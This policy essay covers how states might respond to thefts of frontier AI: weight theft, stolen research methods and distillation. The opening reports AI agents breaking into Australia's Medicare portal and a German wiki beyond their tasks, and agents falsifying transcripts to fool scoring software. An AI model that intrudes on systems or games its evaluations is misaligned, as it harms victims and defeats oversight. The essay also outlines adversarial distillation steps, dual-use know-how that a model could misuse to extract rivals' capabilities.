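In an earlier incident, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had accessed public and non-public files, but that investigators did not believe it had reached personal information. The agent also created a small test file on the server and read it back. An investigator who found that file with no explanation could reasonably wonder whether somebody was checking that they could alter the system later.

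Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to June 19, Australian time. OpenAI had documented it internally by August 12 but did not notify the agency that runs the portal until September 10, 83 days after the break-in. It emailed an inbox for public tips, where staff saw the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about a week after that. On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, had published a notice about the Hugging Face incident, apparently unaware that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian system the month before.

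Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. Australia is a close ally of the United States, and Albanese treated the breach as a failure by the company. Anthropic has had a similar problem. The law firm Sparke Helmore notes that Anthropic reported on July 30 that one of its models had compromised three organizations during tests.

### If the victim had been a rival

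If Hugging Face had been a Chinese AI laboratory and the agents had reached machines running a major training job, China's investigators would have found stolen passwords, control over production servers, and the name of a server at an American company with a US defense contract. They would have correctly identified this as an attack from OpenAI's systems, but would naturally have gone on to conclude, wrongly, that Washington had ordered it.

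The training job would have made sabotage harder to rule out. A run that fails as often as Llama 3's did would stop about 16 times in any two days, and each stoppage after the discovery of an intruder would look suspicious. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. He took this to mean that they weren't trying to break things, but an officer looking for sabotage could read the same record as a rehearsal.

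If Beijing had demanded an explanation on July 16, American officials would have denied any involvement in good faith, because even OpenAI did not make the connection until July 20. OpenAI's public admission on July 21 would then have looked like a cover story invented after the denial failed.

OpenAI could have offered its records as proof, but it would have struggled to convince others with them. METR's investigators had over a thousand transcripts of the agents' work and relied heavily on AI to read them, though they describe the AI as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that the agents had falsified to fool the scoring software. OpenAI also withheld some details to protect its intellectual property. METR accepted those limits, but a hostile government probably wouldn't, and OpenAI would be very unlikely to invite Chinese investigators to search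 its research systems.

A state could also mistake sabotage for an accident. A government that had ordered an attack could blame a runaway test, an excuse that has been believable since July 2026. Always accepting this excuse would invite more attacks, but a victim that always rejected it would eventually punish an accident. The victim could reduce both risks by demanding that the developer stop its agents and preserve the evidence, perhaps through the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026, and by withholding penalties until it had an answer. Waiting would be much harder if the attack were still under way, or if officials thought a rival was close to a decisive lead, though they seldom have enough information to judge that.

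A prompt warning from the developer would help more than any later explanation, because a state conducting covert sabotage has little reason to alert its victim. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but took about four weeks to tell Australia after documenting the Medicare breach. Nolan (2026) reports that another group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story.

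## Should weight theft, stolen research secrets and distillation be treated alike?

A rival that wants a frontier model's abilities can copy the model's weights, steal the research that produced it, or train its own model on the original's answers. These methods differ in what the rival gets, how likely the owner is to notice, and whether any law forbids them, though American politicians often call all three theft.

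| | Copying the weights | Stealing research secrets | Distilling the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the taker gains | The finished model with all its abilities | Methods for building this model and later ones | Some of the model's skills, in the taker's own model |
| How fast the gain fades | Within months, as newer models overtake it | When others publish or rediscover the methods | With each new release, unless the taker keeps querying |
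| Compute needed | Enough to run the model | Enough to experiment and train | Enough to train or adapt another model |
| How visible the act is | Possibly invisible | Often invisible | Leaves records with whoever hosts the model |
| US law | Computer crime and trade secrets | Trade secrets, or economic espionage if done for a foreign government | Mostly contract, with possible fraud if accounts are fake |

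Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) notes that distillation is not illegal and is also common outside China. OpenAI restricts customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models, and Anthropic has a similar rule, but breaking such a rule is mainly a breach of contract. A prosecutor would need evidence of further wrongdoing, such as the use of false identities or stolen passwords. American copyright law generally protects only works with a human author, so it gives developers little help.

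The difference in compute affects what a penalty can achieve. A 2-terabyte model would fit in the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running it would take a few more for working memory. An intelligence service could easily get that many, so cutting off its supply of new chips would not stop it from using stolen weights for hacking. A company that wanted to serve millions of customers, or to turn stolen methods into a new frontier model, would need thousands of chips, so export controls would hurt it much more.

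### Are weights the greatest prize?

RAND's security levels, and most of the safeguards that developers describe, focus on protecting the weights file. That focus makes sense if the file is the most valuable thing a thief could take, but recent disclosures from Anthropic give some reason to doubt that it is.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released data on how the company's models have improved since 2023. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If better methods account for most of the progress, they may be more valuable to a thief than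 a single aging model.

Anthropic's own scores show how quickly a stolen model can fall behind. The company rates its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Three unreleased models scored 175.8 in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. By early December, the strongest model Anthropic had released, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, so someone who had stolen the August model would have had a weaker model than the one Anthropic was selling to the public.

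Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Yet their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The gains came mostly from what Anthropic did after pretraining, and a thief could not have learned those methods from a copy of the first model.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a developer using the latest methods could match a model that took $300 million of compute to train for $50 million a year later, and for about $8 million after two years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) considers only the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, and estimates that the compute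 needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Matching the $300 million model would then cost between $5 million and $19 million after one year. Some of that decline may come from distillation, since developers that are catching up can train on the outputs of more advanced models.

Stolen weights lose value this fast only to someone who knows the current methods. They would stay useful much longer to a state whose developers are years behind.

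The argument for research secrets has limits. Kaplan, who was writing about how to measure AI progress rather than about espionage, also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Some "algorithmic" progress is also hard to steal. Anthropic, for example, trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning environments, or practice tasks. A spy could learn that a certain kind of task works well, but the spy's employer would still have to build the tasks.

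A thief can also use a stolen model to train a successor, by questioning it in private with no limits on volume and no risk of a closed account. And a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to do damage. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party gave the example of a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.AI. An American developer had reported in September that it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged in April to be too dangerous for general release. A thief who had taken Mythos Preview's weights in April would have had five months to use them while few others had anything comparable.

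Weights are therefore probably more valuable than methods to a government that wants a specific dangerous ability soon, or that has few chips. A rival that has large data centers and wants to stay at the frontier would gain more from the methods. Anthropic guards its methods closely. It redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that evaluators found most informative, and explained that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

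### How distillation works

In distillation, developers use a stronger "teacher" model to train a "student". Many do this legitimately, for example to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes how a developer can do the same to a competitor's model. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. **Get access.** Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese developer has to go through resellers, who run large networks of accounts under false details.
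2. **Ask questions.** The developer writes thousands or millions of prompts aimed at the skill it wants, such as fixing software, and often asks the teacher to write out its reasoning step by step.
3. **Clean the answers.** It throws out errors and duplicates, sometimes with the teacher's help.
4. **Train the student to imitate.** The student reads each prompt and tries to predict the teacher's answer one piece at a time. Training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's next word more likely.
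5. **Use the teacher as a grader.** The student attempts new problems, the teacher scores the attempts, and training rewards whatever scored well.

In the fourth step, the student's error on one of the teacher's answers is the sum of −ln(p) over every word in the answer, where p is the probability the student assigned to that word. A word with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the error. Once training raises the probability to 0.5, the word adds only about 0.7. Someone with the teacher's weights could also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every other possible word, so the student would learn more from each answer. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text.

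Reuters reported that in a small distillation project in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and put together 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In their published paper on the project, they warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

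### The campaigns against American models

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of running much larger campaigns, totalling more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

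Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence, using internet addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that saw the same activity. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

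No government could expect evidence this good after a theft of weights. But a model's maker can see less when customers reach the model through a cloud company. CNAS notes that Amazon promises not to share its cloud customers' prompts and answers with the companies that make the models. If a developer spreads its queries over several services, each service receives only part of them.

In September 2026, a joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Accusing Beijing of knowing about the extraction is much weaker than accusing it of directing it, and a government would need more than this to punish Beijing rather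 than the companies.

Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the public record. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which first came out in December 2024 and January 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek could not have distilled those three by mid-2025, though later updates to its models may explain some of the mismatch. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These errors do not refute the main charge, which Anthropic's logs independently support for three of the six companies, but they would give Beijing an easy reply if Washington used the advisory to justify a penalty.

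### How much did the Chinese developers gain?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

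To quantify the gain, CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even divided among three companies, this exceeds by orders of magnitude the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to train R1 by imitation. An equal split would actually give each company about 8 to 21 times that figure, and DeepSeek had only about 1% of the exchanges. If those were of average length, it collected about 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's imitation data. MiniMax collected far more. On the published numbers, the claim that distillation was central is therefore much stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek, unless DeepSeek took much more from other American companies or through accounts that Anthropic missed.

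The volume of distilled data is also a poor guide to how much a model benefits from it. According to CNAS, measuring the benefit properly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require private data that outsiders don't have. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding tests than on abstract puzzles, but this pattern could come from distillation or from developers focusing on the skills that customers pay for.

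Competent companies with limited money keep using distillation, which is the best evidence that it helps. CNAS makes this point, and it is a strong argument that the gain is worth more than the queries cost. It doesn't show that these companies would be far behind without distillation.

### Beijing's reply

In July 2026, officials from the US Commerce Department raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. Reuters reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, said it was open to acting in cases that amounted to intellectual property theft, and made no specific commitments. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation to spread AI through manufacturing, but Reuters found none in which it told companies to distill American models.

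Later that month, China's commerce ministry urged Washington to stop its "smearing and sanction threats" and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (Asharq Al-Awsat, *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms*, 2026). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) confirms that developers in each country borrow from the other, and that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. But building on weights that their owner has published is very different from using false accounts to get past a ban. The ministry's comparison would be stronger if it could show that American companies had broken the terms of a closed Chinese model.

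In July, China too discussed making the theft or leaking of its AI technology a national security offense. Such a rule would weaken Beijing's argument that Washington exaggerates when it treats AI theft as a security matter.

### What the United States has done

In a memorandum issued on April 23, 2026 (NSTM-4), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promised to share information with developers, help them coordinate, work out best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The administration named no penalty. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn their foreign counterparts, and sent Beijing a formal message.

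Congress was working on something more specific. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorization in order to build or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of the following:

- get around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials;
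- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's answers to train another model.

Investigators could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, pattern and timing. Under the bill as introduced in April, the State Department would publish a list of attackers, and the president could freeze their assets. Officials would also vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 22, after which it still needed to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president.

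The bill's definition could cover an academic project with 5,000 answers, because the third condition is enough by itself and the bill sets no minimum volume. It applies to any foreign person who carries out an attack, so a startup in France could also be listed. But the definition depends on querying a model, so despite the bill's title it does not seem to cover a hacker who copies the weights file. Prosecutors can already use criminal laws against weight theft, but the bill's sanctions would not apply to it, even though it is the gravest of the three acts.

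Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese AI model makers with sanctions in July (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). The September advisory followed. The two House committees' November report then found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. One of its recommendations was to "impose costs on illicit extraction".

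As of early December 2026, the United States had announced no sanctions specifically for distillation. On October 19, however, it sanctioned five Chinese organizations under a law against trade secret theft, according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). Those sanctions concerned Linwei Ding, who had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Z.AI had been on the Entity List since January 2025 for helping China's military modernize, but according to the agencies, it still distilled GPT-5.5 in 2026.

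Sanctions on Chinese developers would also hurt American companies that use their models. The House committees found that businesses across the economy already use these models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Just Security warns that freezing a Chinese developer's assets would disrupt payments, hosting and licenses, and leave American firms that had built products on its open models unsure of their position.

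### One red line or several?

Supporters of a single red line can argue that all three acts let a rival catch up without doing the work itself. If the United States threatened serious penalties only for stealing weights, Chinese developers would have more reason to distill. CNAS points out that distillation gets around the defenses American companies have built for their weights. A line around weights alone would also invite salami slicing, since a rival could get methods from an employee and skills from a million queries without ever taking the weights. A single line would also be simpler, which would make it easier to announce and remember.

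But people would cross such a line every day. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation has become mainstream in Chinese industry. One reseller network described by Anthropic ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. No government would freeze assets or blacklist a company for each breach, so the threat would lose credibility almost immediately. 2026 already looks like a mild version of this. There were accusations in February, April and September and a threat in July, but no penalty for distillation by December.

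Michael Mazarr's survey of deterrence research suggests that leaders judge each threat mainly by how the other side has behaved in similar cases. If so, leaving distillation unpunished need not make a threat over weight theft less believable, but it would if Washington had drawn a single red line against both.

Graded penalties avoid this problem but need definitions of their own. Companies can do more to prevent distillation themselves than the other two acts, by checking identities, closing accounts and sharing evidence. The three agencies also advise developers to "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. But a Chinese company that found its new model had learned from deliberately spoiled answers might call it sabotage, and a developer that suspected the wrong customer would be selling bad answers to a legitimate user. Government penalties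 make most sense for large campaigns that use false identities and continue after a warning. Blacklisting the company responsible or imposing limited financial sanctions on it would be severe enough.

Just Security argues for keeping even these penalties optional, because a president who can hold back sanctions has something to bargain with. This is reasonable for distillation, where the aim is to get companies to stop. It suits weight theft less well, because a thief can always keep a copy, which leaves little to bargain for afterwards. The threat of sanctions is useful there mainly as a deterrent, so potential thieves have to believe it beforehand.

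Research secrets are the hardest of the three to classify. Kaplan's account suggests they can be worth as much as the weights, but a red line against stealing them would be hard to define because engineers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Proving that a state was involved is also difficult. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage, but the judge later dismissed those charges and imposed a 12-month sentence for trade secret theft, according to AP's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing.

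A government could get around this by basing its most serious red line on how the thief got in rather than on what the thief took. That line would forbid foreign intelligence services from breaking into a frontier developer, or planting an agent there, to take its weights or closely held methods. An engineer who leaves for a competitor would be subject to ordinary law, and a company that distills a developer's model would face trade penalties. Because break-in attempts are constant, the most serious penalty would have to apply only to successful thefts.

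Other governments can copy whatever rule Washington chooses. According to the House committees, some new licenses for Chinese open models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If breaking a developer's terms is enough to count as an attack under American law, China could write the same test into its own rules on AI theft and apply it to American companies that have built on Chinese models without such an agreement.

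## How has the United States answered Chinese technology espionage?

Since 2014, the United States has answered Chinese technology theft with indictments, trade blacklisting, tariffs and financial sanctions. It has not used force, and apart from the tariffs, its penalties have targeted individuals and companies rather than China as a whole. It would probably start with the same measures if a frontier model were stolen.

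| Case | What the thieves took | Period of theft | First public US penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army Unit 61398 | Reactor designs, company emails, legal strategy | 2006–2014 | Indictment, May 2014 |
| APT10 hacking group | Hundreds of gigabytes from companies and government agencies | About 2006–2018 | Indictment, December 2018 |
| Micron | Designs and manufacturing methods for memory chips | 2015–2016 | Blacklisting, October 2018 |
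| Linwei Ding | Google's designs for AI supercomputers | 2022–2023 | Indictment, March 2024 |

### Five officers and a pledge

In May 2014, a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five Chinese army officers on 31 counts. It was the first American case against state officials for hacking, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*. Prosecutors alleged that one officer stole designs for reactor piping from Westinghouse in 2010, while the company was building four reactors in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. They alleged that another took thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including letters from its lawyers about a trade case against Chinese competitors. Much of this material was useful for negotiation or litigation rather than for copying a product.

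China denied the charges, pulled out of a joint working group on cyber issues, and never handed over the officers, so none of them stood trial.

Washington then threatened sanctions, a more costly penalty. In April 2015, President Obama signed an order allowing the government to freeze the assets of foreign hackers, and by the end of August newspapers reported that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. On September 25, Obama and Chinese President Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for economic advantage, or knowingly help anyone else do so.

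The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, which both countries practice. That summer, the US government had disclosed that hackers had taken the records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel agency. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect and said one had to salute the Chinese for it. A Chinese intelligence service could therefore argue that it had not broken the pledge if it stole model weights for its own hacking operations, but it clearly would have if it passed them to a Chinese AI company.

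### Did the pledge reduce hacking?

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) checked the pledge against the security company's records of break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It found 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States, according to The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016). The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its word.

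The pledge can't explain most of this decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye found a further drop just before Xi's visit to Washington and suggested that Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment. After the pledge, 13 groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

American pressure is one possible cause of the decline. The indictment came just before it, and some Obama administration officials took the drop as proof that their approach had worked, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline, but it may well have led to the pledge.

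Reform inside China fits the timing of the decline about as well. After taking power in late 2012, Xi cracked down on officials who used state resources for their own ends, which probably discouraged military hackers from taking private work. In February 2014 he took charge of a new body for internet security. His main reorganization of the army's cyber forces came at the end of 2015, after most of the decline.

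The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, mostly through its customers, and a skeptic quoted by The Christian Science Monitor called this a small sample. Later charges against APT10 support this suspicion. Prosecutors said that from about 2014 the group broke into companies that manage other businesses' computer networks, so a single intrusion could give it access to many victims. A count of break-ins would understate that kind of theft.

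The number of crude break-ins probably did drop, since a fall of more than 90% is too large to dismiss as a sampling accident. It is much less certain how far China's theft declined. The restraint also did not last. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement.

### The cases of 2018

The APT10 indictment named two men who, prosecutors said, worked with a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. APT10 had allegedly stolen data from more than 45 technology companies and the personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel. Britain, Australia and other allies blamed China the same day. The two men remained in China, where the United States could not arrest them. The European Union later sanctioned one of them and his employer.

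The US response to the theft from Micron, an American memory chip maker, did far more damage. According to prosecutors, engineers at Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary took its secrets to UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, and one downloaded more than 900 files before leaving. UMC was developing memory chips for Fujian Jinhua, a new manufacturer backed by the Chinese state. Prosecutors valued the secrets at up to $8.75 billion.

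On October 29, 2018, the US Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Three days later, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Jinhua, UMC and three engineers. American equipment makers withdrew their staff from Jinhua's factory, UMC suspended its work on the project, and within months the factory was close to a standstill.

The prosecution achieved less than the blacklisting. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but in February 2024 a judge acquitted Jinhua because prosecutors had not proved its part in the theft. By then, the blacklisting had restricted Jinhua's access to American equipment for more than five years. China still got a memory-chip industry because another company, CXMT, succeeded after Jinhua had failed.

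The broadest response was tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative penalize unfair foreign practices. In March 2018, after a seven-month investigation, the office concluded that China pressured foreign companies to hand over technology and supported hacking of American businesses. The first tariffs, 25% on $34 billion of goods a year, took effect that July, and by late 2019 the tariffs covered more than $300 billion. China retaliated with tariffs of its own. In a trade deal signed in January 2020, it promised to better protect trade secrets, including against hacking.

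When the US Trade Representative reviewed the tariffs in 2024, it found that Chinese cybertheft had continued and in some respects grown worse. The tariffs were poorly suited to stopping it because they addressed many complaints about Chinese industrial policy at once. Beijing had no reason to expect relief if it ended only the hacking.

### Linwei Ding

The Ding case is the closest the courts have come to frontier AI. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, a number that rose to more than 1,000 in a later indictment, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking equipment, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

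According to the 2024 indictment, he copied text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, then turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him escape detection. This simple method works well for stealing research secrets but would be impractical for terabytes of weights.

While still at Google, Ding became involved with a Chinese company that offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to train large AI models. After an 11-day trial, a jury found him guilty in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison. Those counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors pointed to company documents about adapting Google's platform to China's needs, and to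 his application to a talent program sponsored by the Chinese government.

Judge Vince Chhabria found this insufficient and threw out the espionage convictions on August 20, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that nothing at trial tied any of Ding's colleagues in China to the government. He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

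The trade secret convictions stood, each carrying a maximum of ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, reported as $25,000 by Business Today and as $2,500 by Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Justice Department and Ding are both appealing.

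American authorities had caught the thief and obtained the files and his company's plans, but they still could not prove a link to Beijing in court. They might have better evidence against a foreign intelligence service that hacked a developer, but much of it would come from secret sources they would not want to reveal at trial.

### Sanctions that need no conviction

US officials can penalize a foreign company on much less evidence than a criminal court requires. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* explains that to add an organization to the Entity List, they need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that its activities threaten American security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers anywhere in the world then need a license to send it goods covered by US export rules. If officials apply a "presumption of denial", they refuse the license unless the supplier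 gives them a strong reason to grant it. The organization can still keep its bank accounts and its American customers.

A listed AI company can get around this in several ways. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that Chinese developers have rented American chips through intermediaries and shipped their training data to data centers in Southeast Asia. Some listed companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks. In September 2025, the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, but Washington suspended the rule until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with Beijing.

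Blocking sanctions, which freeze a target's assets, are harsher. A president can impose them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. Obama's 2015 order on hackers used this power. The freeze automatically covers companies at least half owned by the target. Just Security recommends reserving these sanctions for Chinese AI companies that continue after milder penalties, partly because China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals that the United States can't readily get elsewhere.

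Congress tried to make punishment less optional with the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which became law in January 2023. It requires the president to identify foreign individuals and organizations that knowingly took part in or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets that poses a significant threat to national security or the economy. The president must impose at least five of twelve listed penalties on each organization and freeze the assets of each individual. The law doesn't require a foreign government to be involved, so the gap that defeated the espionage case against Ding wouldn't prevent these penalties.

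The law went unused for three years. On February 24, 2026, the State Department sanctioned a Russian, Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Operation Zero, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) and Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* both describe this as the first action under the law. Operation Zero buys and resells exploits, tools that take advantage of software flaws. It had acquired some that an executive, Peter Williams, stole from an American defense contractor. Williams had pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Treasury Department sanctioned Zelenyuk and Operation Zero the same day under Obama's 2015 order, so the new law added little to what the government could already do.

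The second known use came in October 2026 and concerned Ding. It covered Zhisuan as well as MiraclePlus, a Beijing startup investor that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, lists five penalties against the MiraclePlus funds, which is the legal minimum:

- a freeze on assets and a ban on almost all transactions
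- a ban on loans of more than $10 million a year from American financial institutions
- a ban on foreign exchange transactions under US jurisdiction
- a ban on bank transfers under US jurisdiction
- a ban on significant American investment in their shares or debt

The freeze already prevents most of what the other four penalties forbid, so requiring all five is less strict than it sounds. How severe the penalties are depends mainly on whether the president includes the freeze.

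Beijing said it would respond to the sanctions with unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions came more than four years after Ding's first uploads and two months after the judge rejected the espionage charges.

### What the record predicts for stolen weights

If a Chinese intelligence service stole a frontier model, the United States would most likely indict named officers, blacklist any front company or institute involved, and persuade allies to join in blaming China. It might also freeze the assets of the individuals and companies. Penalties on the ministry in charge, or on a major Chinese bank, would go beyond anything the United States has done in response to technology theft.

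The response would probably also come late. In the Ding case, the first public penalty came almost two years after his first uploads, and in the Micron case it came about two and a half years after the last theft. Stolen weights fall behind newer models within months, so a penalty two years later could discourage the next theft but would do almost nothing to limit the use of the model while it was still among the best.

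The Operation Zero case is probably the best precedent, even though the buyer was Russian. Exploits, like weights, are files that are dangerous in the wrong hands, and the owner can't take them back once a thief has copied them. The United States prosecuted the insider who stole the exploits and sanctioned the broker that bought them, but announced no penalty against the Russian state for the theft.

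Washington did the most damage to Jinhua, which needed American equipment to profit from what it had received. A Chinese AI company that sold access to a stolen model would be vulnerable in the same way. An intelligence agency would need far fewer chips, so it would be much harder to hurt, even though it might be more dangerous.

Trade talks could soften the response further. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that the US government had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American telephone companies, in order to protect the trade truce.

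These predictions rest on a few cases under several presidents, and those cases include only public measures. If the United States has answered some thefts with secret cyberattacks, its response has been harsher than the public record shows.

### Would frontier weights be treated differently?

How the United States responded to thefts involving reactor pipes and memory chips may be a poor guide to how it would respond to the theft of a frontier model, because nobody has ever stolen anything comparable from it. Washington might see the theft of a model that could break into well-defended networks, or speed up AI research, as a threat to the balance of power.

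Earlier thefts of military secrets support this objection less than one might expect. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, helped hackers in China steal data on the F-22 and F-35 fighters and the C-17 transport aircraft. The United States had him arrested in Canada in 2014, and he was sentenced to 46 months in prison. In 1999, American intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained classified information about US nuclear warheads through espionage, and that this had probably sped up its own program. Washington reorganized security at its weapons laboratories. It prosecuted the scientist Wen Ho Lee on 59 counts but never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secrets. In 2000, Congress voted to give China permanent normal trade relations.

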